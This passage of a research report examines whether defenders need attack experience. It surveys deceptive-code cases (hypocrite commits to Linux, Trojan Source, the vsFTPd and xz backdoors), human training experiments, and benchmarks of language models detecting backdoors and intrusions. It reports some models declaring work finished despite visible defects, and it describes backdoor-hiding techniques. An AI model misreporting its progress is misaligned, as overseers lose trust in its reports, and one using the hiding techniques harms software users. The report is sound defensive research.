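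The rules also gave extra credit for bugs that the author could pass off as honest mistakes. A reviewer who finds such a bug may never know whether it was deliberate, but can still fix it. In Åkesson's case, testing the program on two scans that differ only in the second half would expose the fault, even if nobody suspected him.

### Flawed patches sent to Linux under false names

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tried a similar deception on reviewers who did not know about it. They sent deliberately flawed patches, which they called "hypocrite commits", to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They sent five patches in August 2020 under two false identities, according to a timeline that Cook (2021) discusses in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*.

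Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* reports that four of the five patches from the university's researchers contained vulnerabilities, and that the Linux kernel maintainers rejected all four. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches into kernel* reports that the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board found none of the buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel.

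Four patches are too few to estimate a detection rate, and a maintainer may reject a patch without seeing its hidden flaw. One reviewer spent time trying to mentor the fake contributor, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). That reviewer apparently took the contributor for a beginner. If so, review stopped the bad code even though the reviewer had not recognized the deception.

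The researchers had not asked the reviewers for consent. In April 2021, after more patches arrived from the university, the senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked the community to stop accepting its contributions and to check all the earlier ones. The audit covered 435 contributions, according to Desde Linux, and a reader of LWN counted 85 developers whom the Linux Technical Advisory Board thanked for helping. Cook distinguished the deliberately flawed patches from others that contained accidental mistakes. The researchers withdrew the paper, which IEEE, the engineers' association due to publish it at its security conference, said had not followed its ethical guidelines. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university apologized for an "inappropriately designed" project.

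Some LWN readers thought the outrage was excessive, and one compared the study to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. Another replied that someone senior approves those exercises and employees have usually agreed to monitoring. A third, one of the researchers who had first complained to the conference, said that a study involving deception needs oversight from an independent committee. After this, few researchers are likely to test unsuspecting reviewers again, so most evidence will come from contests and benchmarks.

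### A trick that a simple rule can catch

In some cases the reviewer cannot see the malicious code at all. Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source* describes an attack using the invisible characters that tell a computer to display text from right to left, as in Arabic and Hebrew. An attacker can put these characters in a program's comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. The characters change the order in which the code appears on screen but not the order in which the computer processes it.

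In one of Boucher and Anderson's examples, a function appears to subtract money from a bank account. An instruction to stop looks like part of a comment above the subtraction, but the computer executes it before reaching the subtraction, so the money stays in the account. They built working examples in 12 programming languages. Experience of attacking or of reading code is little help to a reviewer, because the text on screen differs from the program that runs.

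A tool can catch the trick by looking for the characters. At Boucher and Anderson's request, GitHub, a site that hosts code, searched more than a billion changes made in 2021 for suspicious uses of these characters. It found 7,444, or fewer than one per 130,000 changes. Although 98.8% of these were false positives, a project that receives a few thousand changes a year would seldom have to deal with one.

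Boucher and Anderson contacted 19 organizations in 2021, and nine promised fixes. GitHub now displays a warning when a file contains these characters, and the standard Rust compiler rejects them. These tools protect even programmers who have never heard of the attack.

Someone still had to think of the trick before anyone could write the rule, and the rule covers only that trick. After publication, other programmers suggested a variant that hides an invisible character inside the mark that ends a comment, which a search for right-to-left characters would miss. Boucher and Anderson also replaced a letter in a function's name with an identical-looking letter from another alphabet, creating two functions whose names look the same. The Rust compiler already warned about this, presumably because its developers had thought of it themselves.

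### Comparing a program with its previous version

A more general defense is to watch for new behavior. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that runs a fuzzer on each new version of a program for ten minutes. For every input, Lily records which types of system call the program makes. It raises an alarm if the combination is unusual for the new version and the old version doesn't produce it from the same input.

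One of their examples is a file-transfer program called vsFTPd. In 2011 attackers replaced the official release with a copy that gave full control of the machine to anyone who entered a username containing a smiley face, ":)". The release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines. When the fuzzer happens to enter the smiley, Lily detects an unusual combination of system calls and points the reviewer to seven lines.

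The researchers tested Lily on 13 backdoors, three of them from real incidents, and on ordinary changes to the same programs. They repeated each test 20 times because fuzzing is partly random.

| What Lily checked | Backdoors detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Single changes to the code | 90% of 260 runs | 0.2% of 8,640 runs |
| Whole releases | 83% of 1,000 runs | 4.3% of 1,000 runs |

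If a project accepted 10,000 changes and one contained a backdoor, a false positive rate of 0.2% would mean about 20 false alarms. A maintainer could probably cope with that, especially since Lily narrows each report to a few lines.

Lily has no examples of backdoors to compare a program with, but its designers had to think like attackers when they considered five ways to evade it, including spreading a backdoor over several changes and hiding it where the fuzzer is unlikely to reach. Hiding it from the fuzzer is a serious weakness, because the fuzzer reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average in their tests, though they say that newer test setups usually reach nearly all of them. The xz backdoor included a cryptographic check, which a fuzzer has almost no chance of passing by guesswork. Kokkonis and colleagues say that Lily could have stopped three past attacks, which do not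 include xz.

### Language models looking for planted backdoors

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński et al., 2026) tested whether language models could find backdoors in compiled programs, which contain machine instructions but no readable source code. The researchers added backdoors to several open-source servers and gave each model standard reverse-engineering tools. In most tasks, the model had to say whether a program contained a backdoor and, if so, which function it was in. The researchers had not tried hard to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled person could find them fairly easily.

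The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. When the researchers tested models on clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues say that a practical malware detector would need a false positive rate below 0.001%. An updated ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows large differences between models:

| Model | Backdoors detected | False positives |
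|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex (xhigh) | 46% | 0% |

The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so neither false positive rate is precise. The newest model in the ranking is GPT-5.4, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the individual mistakes are still informative.

In one task, the researchers changed a network server called dnsmasq so that it would run any command it received in a certain kind of message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and recognized that it ran commands, but mistook it for dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts. It never checked where the command came from. The model's knowledge of how dnsmasq normally works made it easier to mistake the backdoor for innocent code, much as Jia Tan's false fix made the memory errors in xz seem innocent.

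Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake in another task. It described in detail how an attacker could run commands through a setting that controls how long a server keeps data, but the source code showed that the server only treats the setting as a number. Imagining an attack doesn't help a defender much unless they also check whether the code allows it.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 89 malicious pull requests (proposed changes to a project's source code) and 50 harmless ones. Because a reviewer can reject a malicious change for the wrong reason, the reviewer must also identify the vulnerability and the evidence for it. The paper's proposed system, PRGuard, suggests a specific vulnerability and then tests whether the project's code supports the suggestion.

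Other attacks may not be visible in any single change. *PRWeaver* (2026) contains 208 attacks in which several pull requests each look reasonable but together produce malicious behavior. The xz attack worked partly this way. In 2023 a contributor called Hans Jansen proposed a way to choose the fastest version of a calculation when the program starts, and the backdoor later used that mechanism to take control. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* notes that the change could have been an innocent improvement. To connect such changes, a reviewer needs either some idea of what an attacker might be building or a tool that tests the finished program.

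### Who has to imagine the trick

A defender can recognize deceptive code without first imagining the deception. Freund found the xz backdoor without looking for one, and a programmer whose compiler rejects right-to-left characters never has to think about Trojan Source. Imagination matters more when someone designs a check, as Boucher and Anderson did, or decides whether to believe an innocent explanation.

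The known cases are a biased sample, because they include only the backdoors that somebody found. One LWN reader pointed out that an attacker could send flawed patches to Linux without publishing a paper about them, and thought that most likely nobody would notice. Backdoors that slow a program down or cause errors are easier to discover than ones that don't. If the xz backdoor had added a hundredth of a second to each login instead of half a second, Freund might never have investigated it. The best chance of finding it might then have been for someone who suspected a trick to read the code carefully.

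Suspecting a trick takes less skill than carrying one out. A reviewer needs some knowledge of how people hide malicious code to ask why a test file is unreadable or where a command comes from, but doesn't need to be able to write a working backdoor. Removing accounts of past attacks from a language model's training data could make the model less likely to flag such signs, and so it might treat more malicious code as innocent, even if it could still follow what the code does.

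## What studies of human defenders show about attack experience

The practitioner's argument depends on the assumption that defenders learn what to look for only by attacking. The direct way to test this is to teach some people to attack, teach similar people to defend, and give both groups the same recognition task. Mink (2009) did this with students in *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit*, a doctoral thesis on ways of teaching security. Other studies compare people who know a lot about security with people who know little. They are weaker evidence about the effect of learning to attack, because the more knowledgeable people may have learned by attacking, by defending or from books.

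### An attack course and a defense course

In March 2007 Mink ran two three-day security courses at RWTH Aachen, a German technical university. More than 100 people applied for 48 places. Mink used a written test to split the chosen students into two halves, one with more prior knowledge and one with less, and then randomly assigned students from each half to an attack-centered or a defense-centered course. The percentages in the thesis are consistent with 22 students in the attack course and 21 in the defense course.

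Both groups heard the same lectures, which covered methods of attack as well as protection, and differed only in their exercises. In the malware module, for example, everyone installed a rootkit, a set of programs that hides an intruder's presence on a computer. The attack group then installed a second rootkit and a program that allows hidden remote logins, while the defense group searched for rootkits and used a tool that detects altered files. The experiment comes close to separating ability from knowledge, since all the students learned how attacks work but one group spent more time carrying them out.

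In the final test, each student played an administrator who had just taken over a company's Linux computer. The students had 50 minutes to find and correct 12 planted problems and complete three configuration tasks, each worth one point. The problems included a rootkit, an extra account with full administrator rights, weak passwords, and a program secretly recording network traffic. To test whether students would believe a detection tool without checking, Mink also included a harmless file whose name makes the tool report a rootkit as one of the 12 problems.

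| Mean score out of 15 | Attack course | Defense course |
|---|---|---|
| Students with less prior knowledge | 5.41 | 5.45 |
| Students with more prior knowledge | 6.82 | 5.96 |
| All students | 6.11 | 5.70 |

The attack group scored 0.41 points higher, but if the two courses were equally effective, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 53% of the time (p = 0.529). The attack course seemed to help only students who already knew more, though that pattern could easily be chance too (p = 0.489).

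The experiment was too small to show that the courses were equally good. Going by Mink's confidence intervals, the true gap could plausibly be anything from about 0.9 points in favor of the defense course to 1.7 points in favor of the attack course. With scores this scattered, a researcher would need more than 400 students in each course to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of 0.41 points. The experiment could not even confirm that students with more prior knowledge did better (p = 0.145).

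Mink also compared the order in which students found the problems. The attack group tended to look for malware first, and found the program recording network traffic earlier and more often. The defense group started with weak passwords and unnecessary network services. It looked for rootkits late, although it had practiced this in the module just before the test. Mink suspected that the attack group had a better sense of which threats were serious. The difference in order is the thesis's most direct support for the idea that attacking teaches people where to look, but Mink did not test whether it was statistically significant.

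### What could have distorted the comparison

The attack course had several accidental advantages. The defense course came first, and computer crashes and full disks delayed its lectures, shortened its exercises and sometimes left no time to discuss the solutions. A week later the teachers knew how to avoid most of these problems, and they gave the same lectures more confidently. The teachers were also the experimenters, so their hopes for the attack course could have influenced how they taught. Mink thought this unlikely because three people shared the teaching and each taught the same modules in both courses.

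The overlap between the courses probably narrowed the gap. Both groups did the same exercises on firewalls and web applications because Mink could not devise a suitable attack exercise for firewalls or a suitable defense exercise for web applications. Administrators also use many of the attackers' tools, for example to find weak passwords on their own systems. Mink concluded that neither course was clearly offensive or defensive.

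Students can also reach the same answer whether they were taught attack or defense. Mink gives the example of a computer whose log files any user can alter. A student from an attack course knows that intruders delete their traces from the logs, and a student from a defense course knows that the logs hold important information about the system. Both should conclude that ordinary users must not be able to change them.

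The gap between the groups also depended on the test. On the written knowledge test, which students took before and after the courses, the attack group gained about 8.6 points out of 41 and the defense group about 5.5. Several questions concerned attacks, including one about which program could be used to flood a network with traffic from many computers. Students who have used such programs have an advantage on that question, but knowing a program's name may do little to help them notice an attack. The groups were much closer on the practical test, which is the better measure of recognition.

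Mink revised the courses, separating them more clearly, and ran them again in Mannheim and Aachen in 2008. For instance, only the attack group now used password-cracking programs, while the defense group spent more time on password rules. Mink and Greifeneder (2010), in *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education*, also report only "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach".

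Some supporters of attack training do not claim that it teaches anything unique. *Why You Should Start with the Offense* (2019) argues that teaching attack is the best way to train security professionals, but also that attack and defense courses convey the same core concepts. Mink considers attack exercises more motivating, partly because a student needs to find only one flaw to prove a system insecure. That is a good reason to offer such exercises, but it does not support the premise that only attackers acquire the knowledge. *Security Awareness Training Through Experiencing the Adversarial* (2023) tested training from the attacker's point of view on 34 people and reports promising results for their motivation to follow security policies, which is different from recognizing attacks.

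### Single events and whole attacks

General security knowledge has a clearer effect than attack training, at least on some tasks. For *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection* (2015), Noam Ben-Asher and Cleotilde Gonzalez built a simplified intrusion detection system and showed sequences of events on a small network to people with and without knowledge of network operations and information security. Participants had to say which events were malicious and whether each sequence amounted to an attack.

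Participants with security knowledge correctly identified more of the malicious events and mistook fewer harmless ones for malicious. They also distinguished between types of attack, while novices did not. But knowledge helped less with the decision about the whole sequence of events, and Lugo, Juozapavicius and colleagues (2025) describe that difference as not significant in *Human-Centric Approach to Cyber Threat Identification*.

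Ben-Asher and Gonzalez concluded that accurate decisions also require situated knowledge, or knowledge of the particular network. Suppose a company's database server sends a lot of data to an outside address at 3 a.m. Anyone with security training will recognize this as a possible theft. An administrator who knows that the company backs up its data to that address every night will not raise an alarm, but will be quicker to raise one if the same transfer happens at noon.

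A person would not find out when the backups run by learning to write exploits. Someone hired to break into that company's network might find out in the process, but so would a new administrator who read the documentation. Time spent on the network may therefore help more than time spent practicing attacks when deciding whether an attack is under way, though Ben-Asher and Gonzalez did not compare the two.

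### Training for an unfamiliar attack

Defenders also have to recognize attacks that differ from the ones they trained on. In *Training for the Unknown*, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) trained 160 people as analysts on a similar simplified system. The participants classified network events belonging to one specific attack and received feedback after each trial. The feedback either used colors to mark every hit, miss, false alarm and correctly dismissed event, or gave only numerical summaries of performance. Participants then classified events that either resembled the training attack or came from a new one.

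Detailed feedback helped people learn faster and made them more accurate. People who saw only summaries failed to learn what some features of the events meant and how to combine them into detection rules. Yet they were better at detecting the new attack, which surprised the researchers. The researchers suggest that people examine an unfamiliar situation more carefully, and that familiarity makes them stop searching sooner.

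None of the participants learned to attack, so the experiment tested only exposure to examples. It supports the weak claim that seeing examples improves recognition, but also suggests that people can learn the examples too narrowly. Some malware classifiers have the same weakness, becoming less accurate on one collection of files after training on another. This surprising result comes from a single experiment and needs repeating, but it is a reason to test any kind of security training on attacks the course did not cover. Mink's final test partly did this, because four of the 12 planted problems required students to apply what they had learned to something new.

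### Comparing experts with novices

A more recent comparison of experts and novices has a serious flaw because the two groups judged different scenarios. In *Comparing the influence of cybersecurity knowledge on attack detection*, Saeed (2024) gave 35 students at Al Neelain University in Sudan ten scenarios involving attacks such as phishing, malware and attempts to overload a network. The 40 security professionals judged three scenarios that were more complex, involving prolonged, targeted intrusions and previously unknown vulnerabilities. Saeed concludes that security knowledge makes people better at detecting malicious events and less likely to misjudge harmless ones.

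That conclusion is plausible, but a difference between the groups' scores could come from the scenarios instead of the people. The professionals' scenarios may have been harder to understand but contained more obvious signs of attack. One mistake also lowers a person's accuracy to 67% when there are three scenarios, but only to 90% when there are ten. The testing conditions differed too, since the students worked in a university computer laboratory and the professionals took part online.

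Lugo and colleagues gave the same scenario to 49 people attending a 2022 exercise organized by the Lithuanian armed forces, in which "red" teams attack and "blue" teams defend. Each participant played a system administrator at a small company where an employee had reported damaged files. They looked through logs, file lists and error messages, and could keep investigating, ask a colleague or report to the head of security. In the scenario, an intruder had copied the customer database and later used ransomware. The researchers graded each report from 0 to 3 on whether it identified the attacker's aims, the weaknesses the attacker had used and the traces left behind.

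This task is closer to explaining an incident than to spotting one, and most participants found it hard, with an average grade of 0.68. Experts scored 0.68 points more than novices on average (p = 0.043), but grades did not differ significantly by education level. Experts may have scored higher partly because they were more thorough. They wrote about 300 more words than novices, and participants who examined more of the evidence and wrote longer reports received higher grades. Those who only called for further investigation had reported before seeing enough of the logs.

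Lugo and colleagues measured expertise on a general scale from basic awareness to expert. They did not separate red-team experience from blue-team experience, although an exercise of this kind would be a good place to do so. An expert on their scale might have learned to interpret a database log by breaking into databases or by running them for ten years.

The University of Waterloo's *You’re better at spotting malware than you think* describes an experiment in which 36 people, from novices to experts, received messages from fake coworkers asking them to install software, some of it malicious. The researchers watched in real time as participants investigated the requests. Researchers could use the same design to compare people trained in attack with people trained in defense and see whether they check different things.

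### Code reviewers who are not thinking about security

Reviewers can miss a flaw, even one they would easily understand, because they are looking for something else. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly professional software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code contained two vulnerabilities. It could log private information when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

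Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group was asked for an ordinary review, and the other three were asked to focus on security. Of those three, one also received a general checklist with 22 items, and another received a shorter checklist tailored to the code.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
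| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues summarize this as an eightfold increase, but that figure refers to odds. The share of participants who found the MD5 flaw roughly tripled, and the share who found the logging flaw rose from one person in 33 to almost half. Adding a checklist made no further significant difference, even when the checklist was tailored to point to the flaws.

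The one-sentence instruction changed what people looked for without teaching them to attack. In the study's statistical models, which took the instructions into account, neither years of professional programming nor experience of security incidents significantly predicted who found either flaw. The only person in the ordinary-review group to notice the logging flaw had been exposed to examples through work, at a bank that sends its staff warnings when card numbers turn up in logs.

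More than a third of the people asked to focus on security still missed the MD5 flaw, and most of those who gave a reason said they lacked the knowledge or experience. They needed to know that MD5 is unsafe, a fact about attacks that a programmer can learn without being able to break a password. Braz and colleagues also cite earlier work by Edmundson and colleagues, who argued that manual review can be impractical because it may take several reviewers to find a vulnerability.

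These results suggest that attack experience may also help by leading people to think about security without being told to, so that they notice flaws during ordinary work. Mink's experiment could not have detected this benefit, because every student had instructions to look for security problems and signs of an intrusion in the final test. If the main benefit of attack training is a habit of suspicion, an employer could get some of it by asking reviewers to check for security flaws. But nobody can give that instruction for every task, and people may stop following it when they rarely find anything.

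### Why attack experience is hard to isolate

People choose whether to learn to attack, and those who do probably already enjoy hunting for flaws. If professional penetration testers read logs better than administrators do, curiosity or persistence might explain the difference as well as their training does. Mink's courses assigned students at random, which deals with this problem within the experiment. But the students had all volunteered for a security course, so the result may not apply to staff whose employer sends them on one. Volunteers also drop out, and 357 of the 522 people who opened Braz and colleagues' online experiment did not finish it.

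Mink's experiment also can't rule out a large benefit from years of writing exploits, because three days of exercises do not produce a skilled attacker. A practitioner could reasonably say that the relevant instincts take years to develop. Researchers can't randomly assign people to ten-year careers, but they could compare experienced attackers with experienced defenders who do equally well on a test of general security knowledge. The two groups might still differ in talent or interests.

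A better experiment on training would give three groups the same lectures on how attacks work. One group would then practice attacks, the second would study records of other people's attacks, and the third would practice configuring and monitoring systems. If the first group did better than the second, it would show that carrying out attacks teaches something that studying them does not. The final test should include harmless systems and count false alarms, because people who have just learned to attack might be too quick to suspect an intrusion. Apart from the decoy rootkit, Mink's test rewarded finding problems and gave little information about false alarms.

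### What carries over to language models

A language model needs knowledge of the specific network as much as a human defender does. Even a model trained on every published exploit lacks details such as when a particular company runs its backups, unless someone provides them or lets the model look them up. Filtering attack material out of the training data would not affect this part of the task, because an operator could supply the same facts to a filtered or an unfiltered model.

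The effect of instructions matters for testing such models. Suppose researchers ask two models for an ordinary code review, and the one trained without attack material finds fewer vulnerabilities. It may have been unable to recognize them, or it may not have looked for them. Repeating the test with an explicit request to look for security flaws would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers can only learn from tests on models whether instructions change a model's results as much as they changed the programmers'.

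The small gap between Mink's groups is a poor guide to how much a model would lose from filtering. The defense students had attended the lectures on attack methods, installed a rootkit and presumably read about real intrusions in the news, so they lacked only some of the practice. A strict filter could also remove the explanations and examples, and the model would then lose knowledge and exposure as well as ability. A closer human equivalent would be an administrator who had never been told what a rootkit is, but none of these experiments deliberately tested anyone like that.

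Some arguments for teaching people to attack have no obvious counterpart for models. For example, learning to attack may keep students interested, but that reason doesn't apply to training a model. Human studies are also hard to interpret because of statistical noise and because people who already like breaking systems may choose to learn attacks. A paired comparison of filtered and unfiltered models on thousands of cases avoids this self-selection and much of the noise.

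## How well language models spot intrusions and analyze malware

Several benchmarks test language models on an analyst's work without requiring them to attack anything. In most of them the model is an agent, meaning it can run tools and read the results before answering. A model can score well by recalling a named attack, reasoning over evidence, or knowing how a healthy system behaves. It matters which of these a benchmark measures, because removing attack material from the training data would most directly threaten the recall of named attacks.

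### Investigating an incident from its logs

For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) re-enacted eight real attacks against a fictional company on Microsoft's cloud and collected the logs in 57 tables. The model receives an alert, some context and a question, such as which account the intruder later used, and has 25 turns to query the tables. A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer scores 0.4 if it contains the evidence one step before the end of the expected trail, or 0.16 if it contains the evidence two steps before.

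Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, averaging 0.606 over 589 questions. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.582, and the older GPT-4o averaged 0.293. The models have to work out for themselves what each table contains, and the main difficulty is writing queries that work. Models whose queries ran successfully more often also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.86. The test clearly measures skill with databases as well as knowledge of security, though stronger models are probably better at both.

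Wu and colleagues also varied which logs GPT-4o could see.

| Logs available | Average score |
|---|---|
| Raw logs and alerts | 0.260 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 |

The alerts come from detection rules and other software, so GPT-4o did best when those tools had already picked out the suspicious events. The comparison exaggerates this effect because Wu and colleagues built the questions from the alerts.

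A note telling the models to consult the alert tables, as human analysts usually do, raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.165 to 0.290 but GPT-4o's only from 0.260 to 0.273. GPT-4o-mini had partly been searching in the wrong place, like the code reviewers who found more flaws when asked to think about security.

Every question in ExCyTIn-Bench starts from an alert, so the models investigate an intrusion that a detector has already spotted. Security Today (2026) describes a harder test, in which models search logs for malicious events without being told how many there are. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, found 3.8% of them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found around 2% and often stopped early, treating the search as complete. A defender has no signal that the work is complete, whereas an attacker can tell when they have gained control of a machine.

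These are very poor results on the task that most resembles spotting an intrusion, but they don't show that the models lacked knowledge of attacks. A model that stops too soon will miss events it would have recognized. The researchers who ran the test think models need a framework that supplies facts about the organization and keeps the investigation going. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which tested 11 models on incident analysis and on telling genuine alerts from false ones, also concludes that the models' reasoning and reliability need to improve.

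### Questions about malware and threat reports

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions instead of open investigations. In the malware part, models are given a record of the processes, files and network connections observed when malicious Windows programs ran in a sandbox. The 609 questions have up to ten options, several of which may be correct, and a model gets credit only for choosing all the correct options and no others. Models scored between 23% and 34%, while random guessing would score about 0.6%.

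The scoring makes the models look worse than they would if each option were graded separately. If its errors were independent, a model that judged each of ten options correctly 90% of the time would get the whole question right only about 35% of the time. The stricter score might still matter to an analyst who wants a complete list of what a program did.

The other part of CyberSOCEval has 588 questions about 45 threat-intelligence reports, which describe attackers and their methods. Models scored 43–53% when given images of the pages, and 5 to 10 percentage points higher when given the text instead. Because the model is given the report, these questions depend less on recall of a particular attack. But some require matching behavior to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and prior knowledge of the catalogue makes this easier.

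Models trained to reason at length before answering gained much less here than in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suggest this is because nobody had trained them to reason about security evidence. The study predates GPT-5 and Claude 4, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

An earlier benchmark, CTIBench, comes closer to testing recall. Deason and colleagues describe its four tasks: answering multiple-choice questions about threats, tracing a vulnerability to its cause, predicting how severe a vulnerability is, and naming the attacker from a description of an attack. A model could do well on these and still be a poor investigator. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which models scored 70% on knowledge tests but only 20–40% on attack scenarios with several steps. It also cites a study in which models did significantly better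 on threat-intelligence questions when they could look up reference material, so operators can supply some of the knowledge that recall tests measure.

### Taking a program apart

Analysts often have to work out what an unfamiliar program does from its machine instructions. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, built a test for language models around fast16, a 2005 sabotage toolkit that alters engineering software so that it gives wrong results. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, which republishes the team's account from July 2026, describes the test's eight stages. The model first finds and labels all the toolkit's parts. It then judges which of several engineering programs fast16 could affect, compares its findings with published claims, writes a report, and reconsiders its conclusions when new evidence arrives.

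In earlier trials, five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did no better than conclude that fast16 was a rootkit. This was wrong, but most human experts had made the same mistake at first. The models were more useful as assistants. With their help, a less experienced analyst could do in 8 to 10 hours what had taken an expert three weeks.

On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 sometimes worked for a day or two without interruption but never got past the first stage. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further, though they tended to declare work finished when it still had visible defects. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in each of three runs. SentinelOne says two of the six model families tested completed all eight.

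Sol mistakenly proposed that fast16 might be a harmless compatibility tool. Fast16 recognizes its targets by patterns of bytes, and Sol had found some of these patterns in two unrelated engineering programs. Sol then checked whether the matches would produce a meaningful set of changes. In the real target they did, but in the other two programs they were scattered fragments, often in code that compilers routinely produce. Correcting the mistake required reasoning about evidence and knowledge of what ordinary programs contain, and skill at writing exploits would not obviously have helped.

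The models had no internet access, so they could not look up what others had written about fast16. Human operators set the goals, released the evidence in stages and challenged weak conclusions. Because there were so few runs, the test is better evidence of what a model can do with supervision than of how often it would succeed.

A single case suggests that models can also recognize malware that signatures miss. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes how an AI agent called Project Ire analyzed a malicious file without being told what it was. Most major security products still failed to flag the file in early June 2026. Ire explained the file function by function, and its account matched another company's published analysis of the same malware family. Microsoft chose this example, so it doesn't show how often Ire detects malware or wrongly flags harmless files.

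DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* uses 19 private programs to rule out recall. Experts wrote the programs and then added defenses against analysis. The best of five models scored 61.4% on average and completely solved 31.5%. Because no model could have read about these programs, the scores must come from reasoning and general knowledge.

### Writing detection rules from threat reports

CTI-REALM tests whether a model can turn a description of an attack into a rule that detects it. Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft took attacks described in 37 public reports, carried them out on their own isolated systems, and recorded one to three days of logs, which also contain harmless activity. In each of 50 tasks, the model is told what behavior to detect, such as someone scheduling a command to run later. It can read the threat reports, examine the logs and search existing rules. It must then write a working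 database query and a rule in Sigma, a common format for detection rules.

The quality of the query and rule counts for 65% of the score. The query's quality depends on how many of the right log entries it returns and how many wrong ones. The other 35% is for intermediate steps: choosing relevant reports, naming the attack techniques, finding the right logs, and running at least two successful queries.

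Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.637, the best of the 16 model configurations in the original study. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* page gives a top score of 0.685 in an update published after a test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports the highest figure, 72.1%, for a system that coordinates several models.

Models averaged 0.585 on Linux computers and 0.282 on cloud systems. Many of the Linux tasks involved a single action, while all the cloud tasks involved attacks with several steps, and models again struggled to connect the evidence, which was spread over different logs.

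Chakraborty and colleagues also removed the threat reports to see whether models relied on them. Five models' scores fell by 0.077 to 0.150, and the researchers conclude that the reports are essential for good detection rules. But most of the drop was automatic, because choosing relevant reports is worth up to 0.125 and a model without reports can't earn those points. Opus 4.6 had earned about 0.10 on this step in the main test, more than the 0.077 it lost in total. The quality of the final rules, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.01 to 0.07.

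The reports may have added little because the task already specifies what to look for and the models could still search existing rules and the catalogue of techniques. An analyst who has to decide which behavior is worth detecting would probably need the reports more.

Another kind of reference text helped more. The researchers gave GPT-5-Mini an expert-written guide with a workflow for writing detection rules, tips on using the tools, and templates. Its score rose from 0.371 to 0.432, which closed a third of the gap to the full GPT-5. Its score for naming attack techniques doubled, from 0.22 to 0.44. The guide covered detection rather than attack, so a model can get better at recognizing attacks without further instruction in carrying them out. But GPT-5-Mini had already learned something about attacks from its training data, and a model without that background might benefit less.

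### Further training on security text

Researchers can also study what recognition requires by adding security text to a model's training and seeing what improves. Two groups have done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Researchers at Cisco created Foundation-Sec-8B by continuing Llama's training on about 5.1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of security text. According to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), the Cisco researchers collected web pages, kept those relevant to security, and removed duplicates and low-quality text.

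*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that, once trained to identify attack techniques in threat reports, did so over 10% better than the original Llama. It lost a little general ability, scoring 0.593 on a general benchmark to Llama's 0.617. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a version trained to follow instructions, which beat both its Llama counterpart and GPT-4o-mini at tracing vulnerabilities to their causes on CTIBench.

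Llama-Primus was trained on two collections, one of hand-selected security text and one of security pages filtered from a large public web dataset. *Primus* (2025) reports that training on either collection raised the model's combined score on seven security benchmarks. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* reports a gain of 15.88 percentage points from using both.

These experiments cannot show whether the gains came from offensive detail or descriptive material. The filters selected pages about security, which include advisories and definitions as well as accounts of how to exploit flaws. Descriptive material seems the more likely source of the gains on the tasks above. Tracing the photo viewer's flaw to a missing length check requires information about what that kind of mistake looks like and what it is called, but not about how to get from a crash to control of the machine. Nobody has confirmed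 this by training one copy of the model on the full text and another on an equal amount of text without the offensive detail.

Alibaba Security AGI Lab deliberately mixed the two kinds of material when training a more recent model. Its *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, a general model, on text that includes proof-of-concept exploits, detection rules, logs and guides to handling incidents. The model's average score on 15 security benchmarks rose from 72.0% to 81.0%. The developers also trained it further on security tasks, so the gain can't be attributed to any one part of the training.

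In the same comparison, later versions of Foundation-Sec-8B and Llama-Primus, trained to reason before answering, averaged 68.5% and 62.9%. Both scored below the plain Qwen3-8B, which had no special security training. This suggests that a better general model can make up for less specialized training, at least on tests of this kind. It doesn't mean that the added security text was useless, because the two specialized models weren't built on Qwen3-8B.

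### Whether the best attackers are also the best analysts

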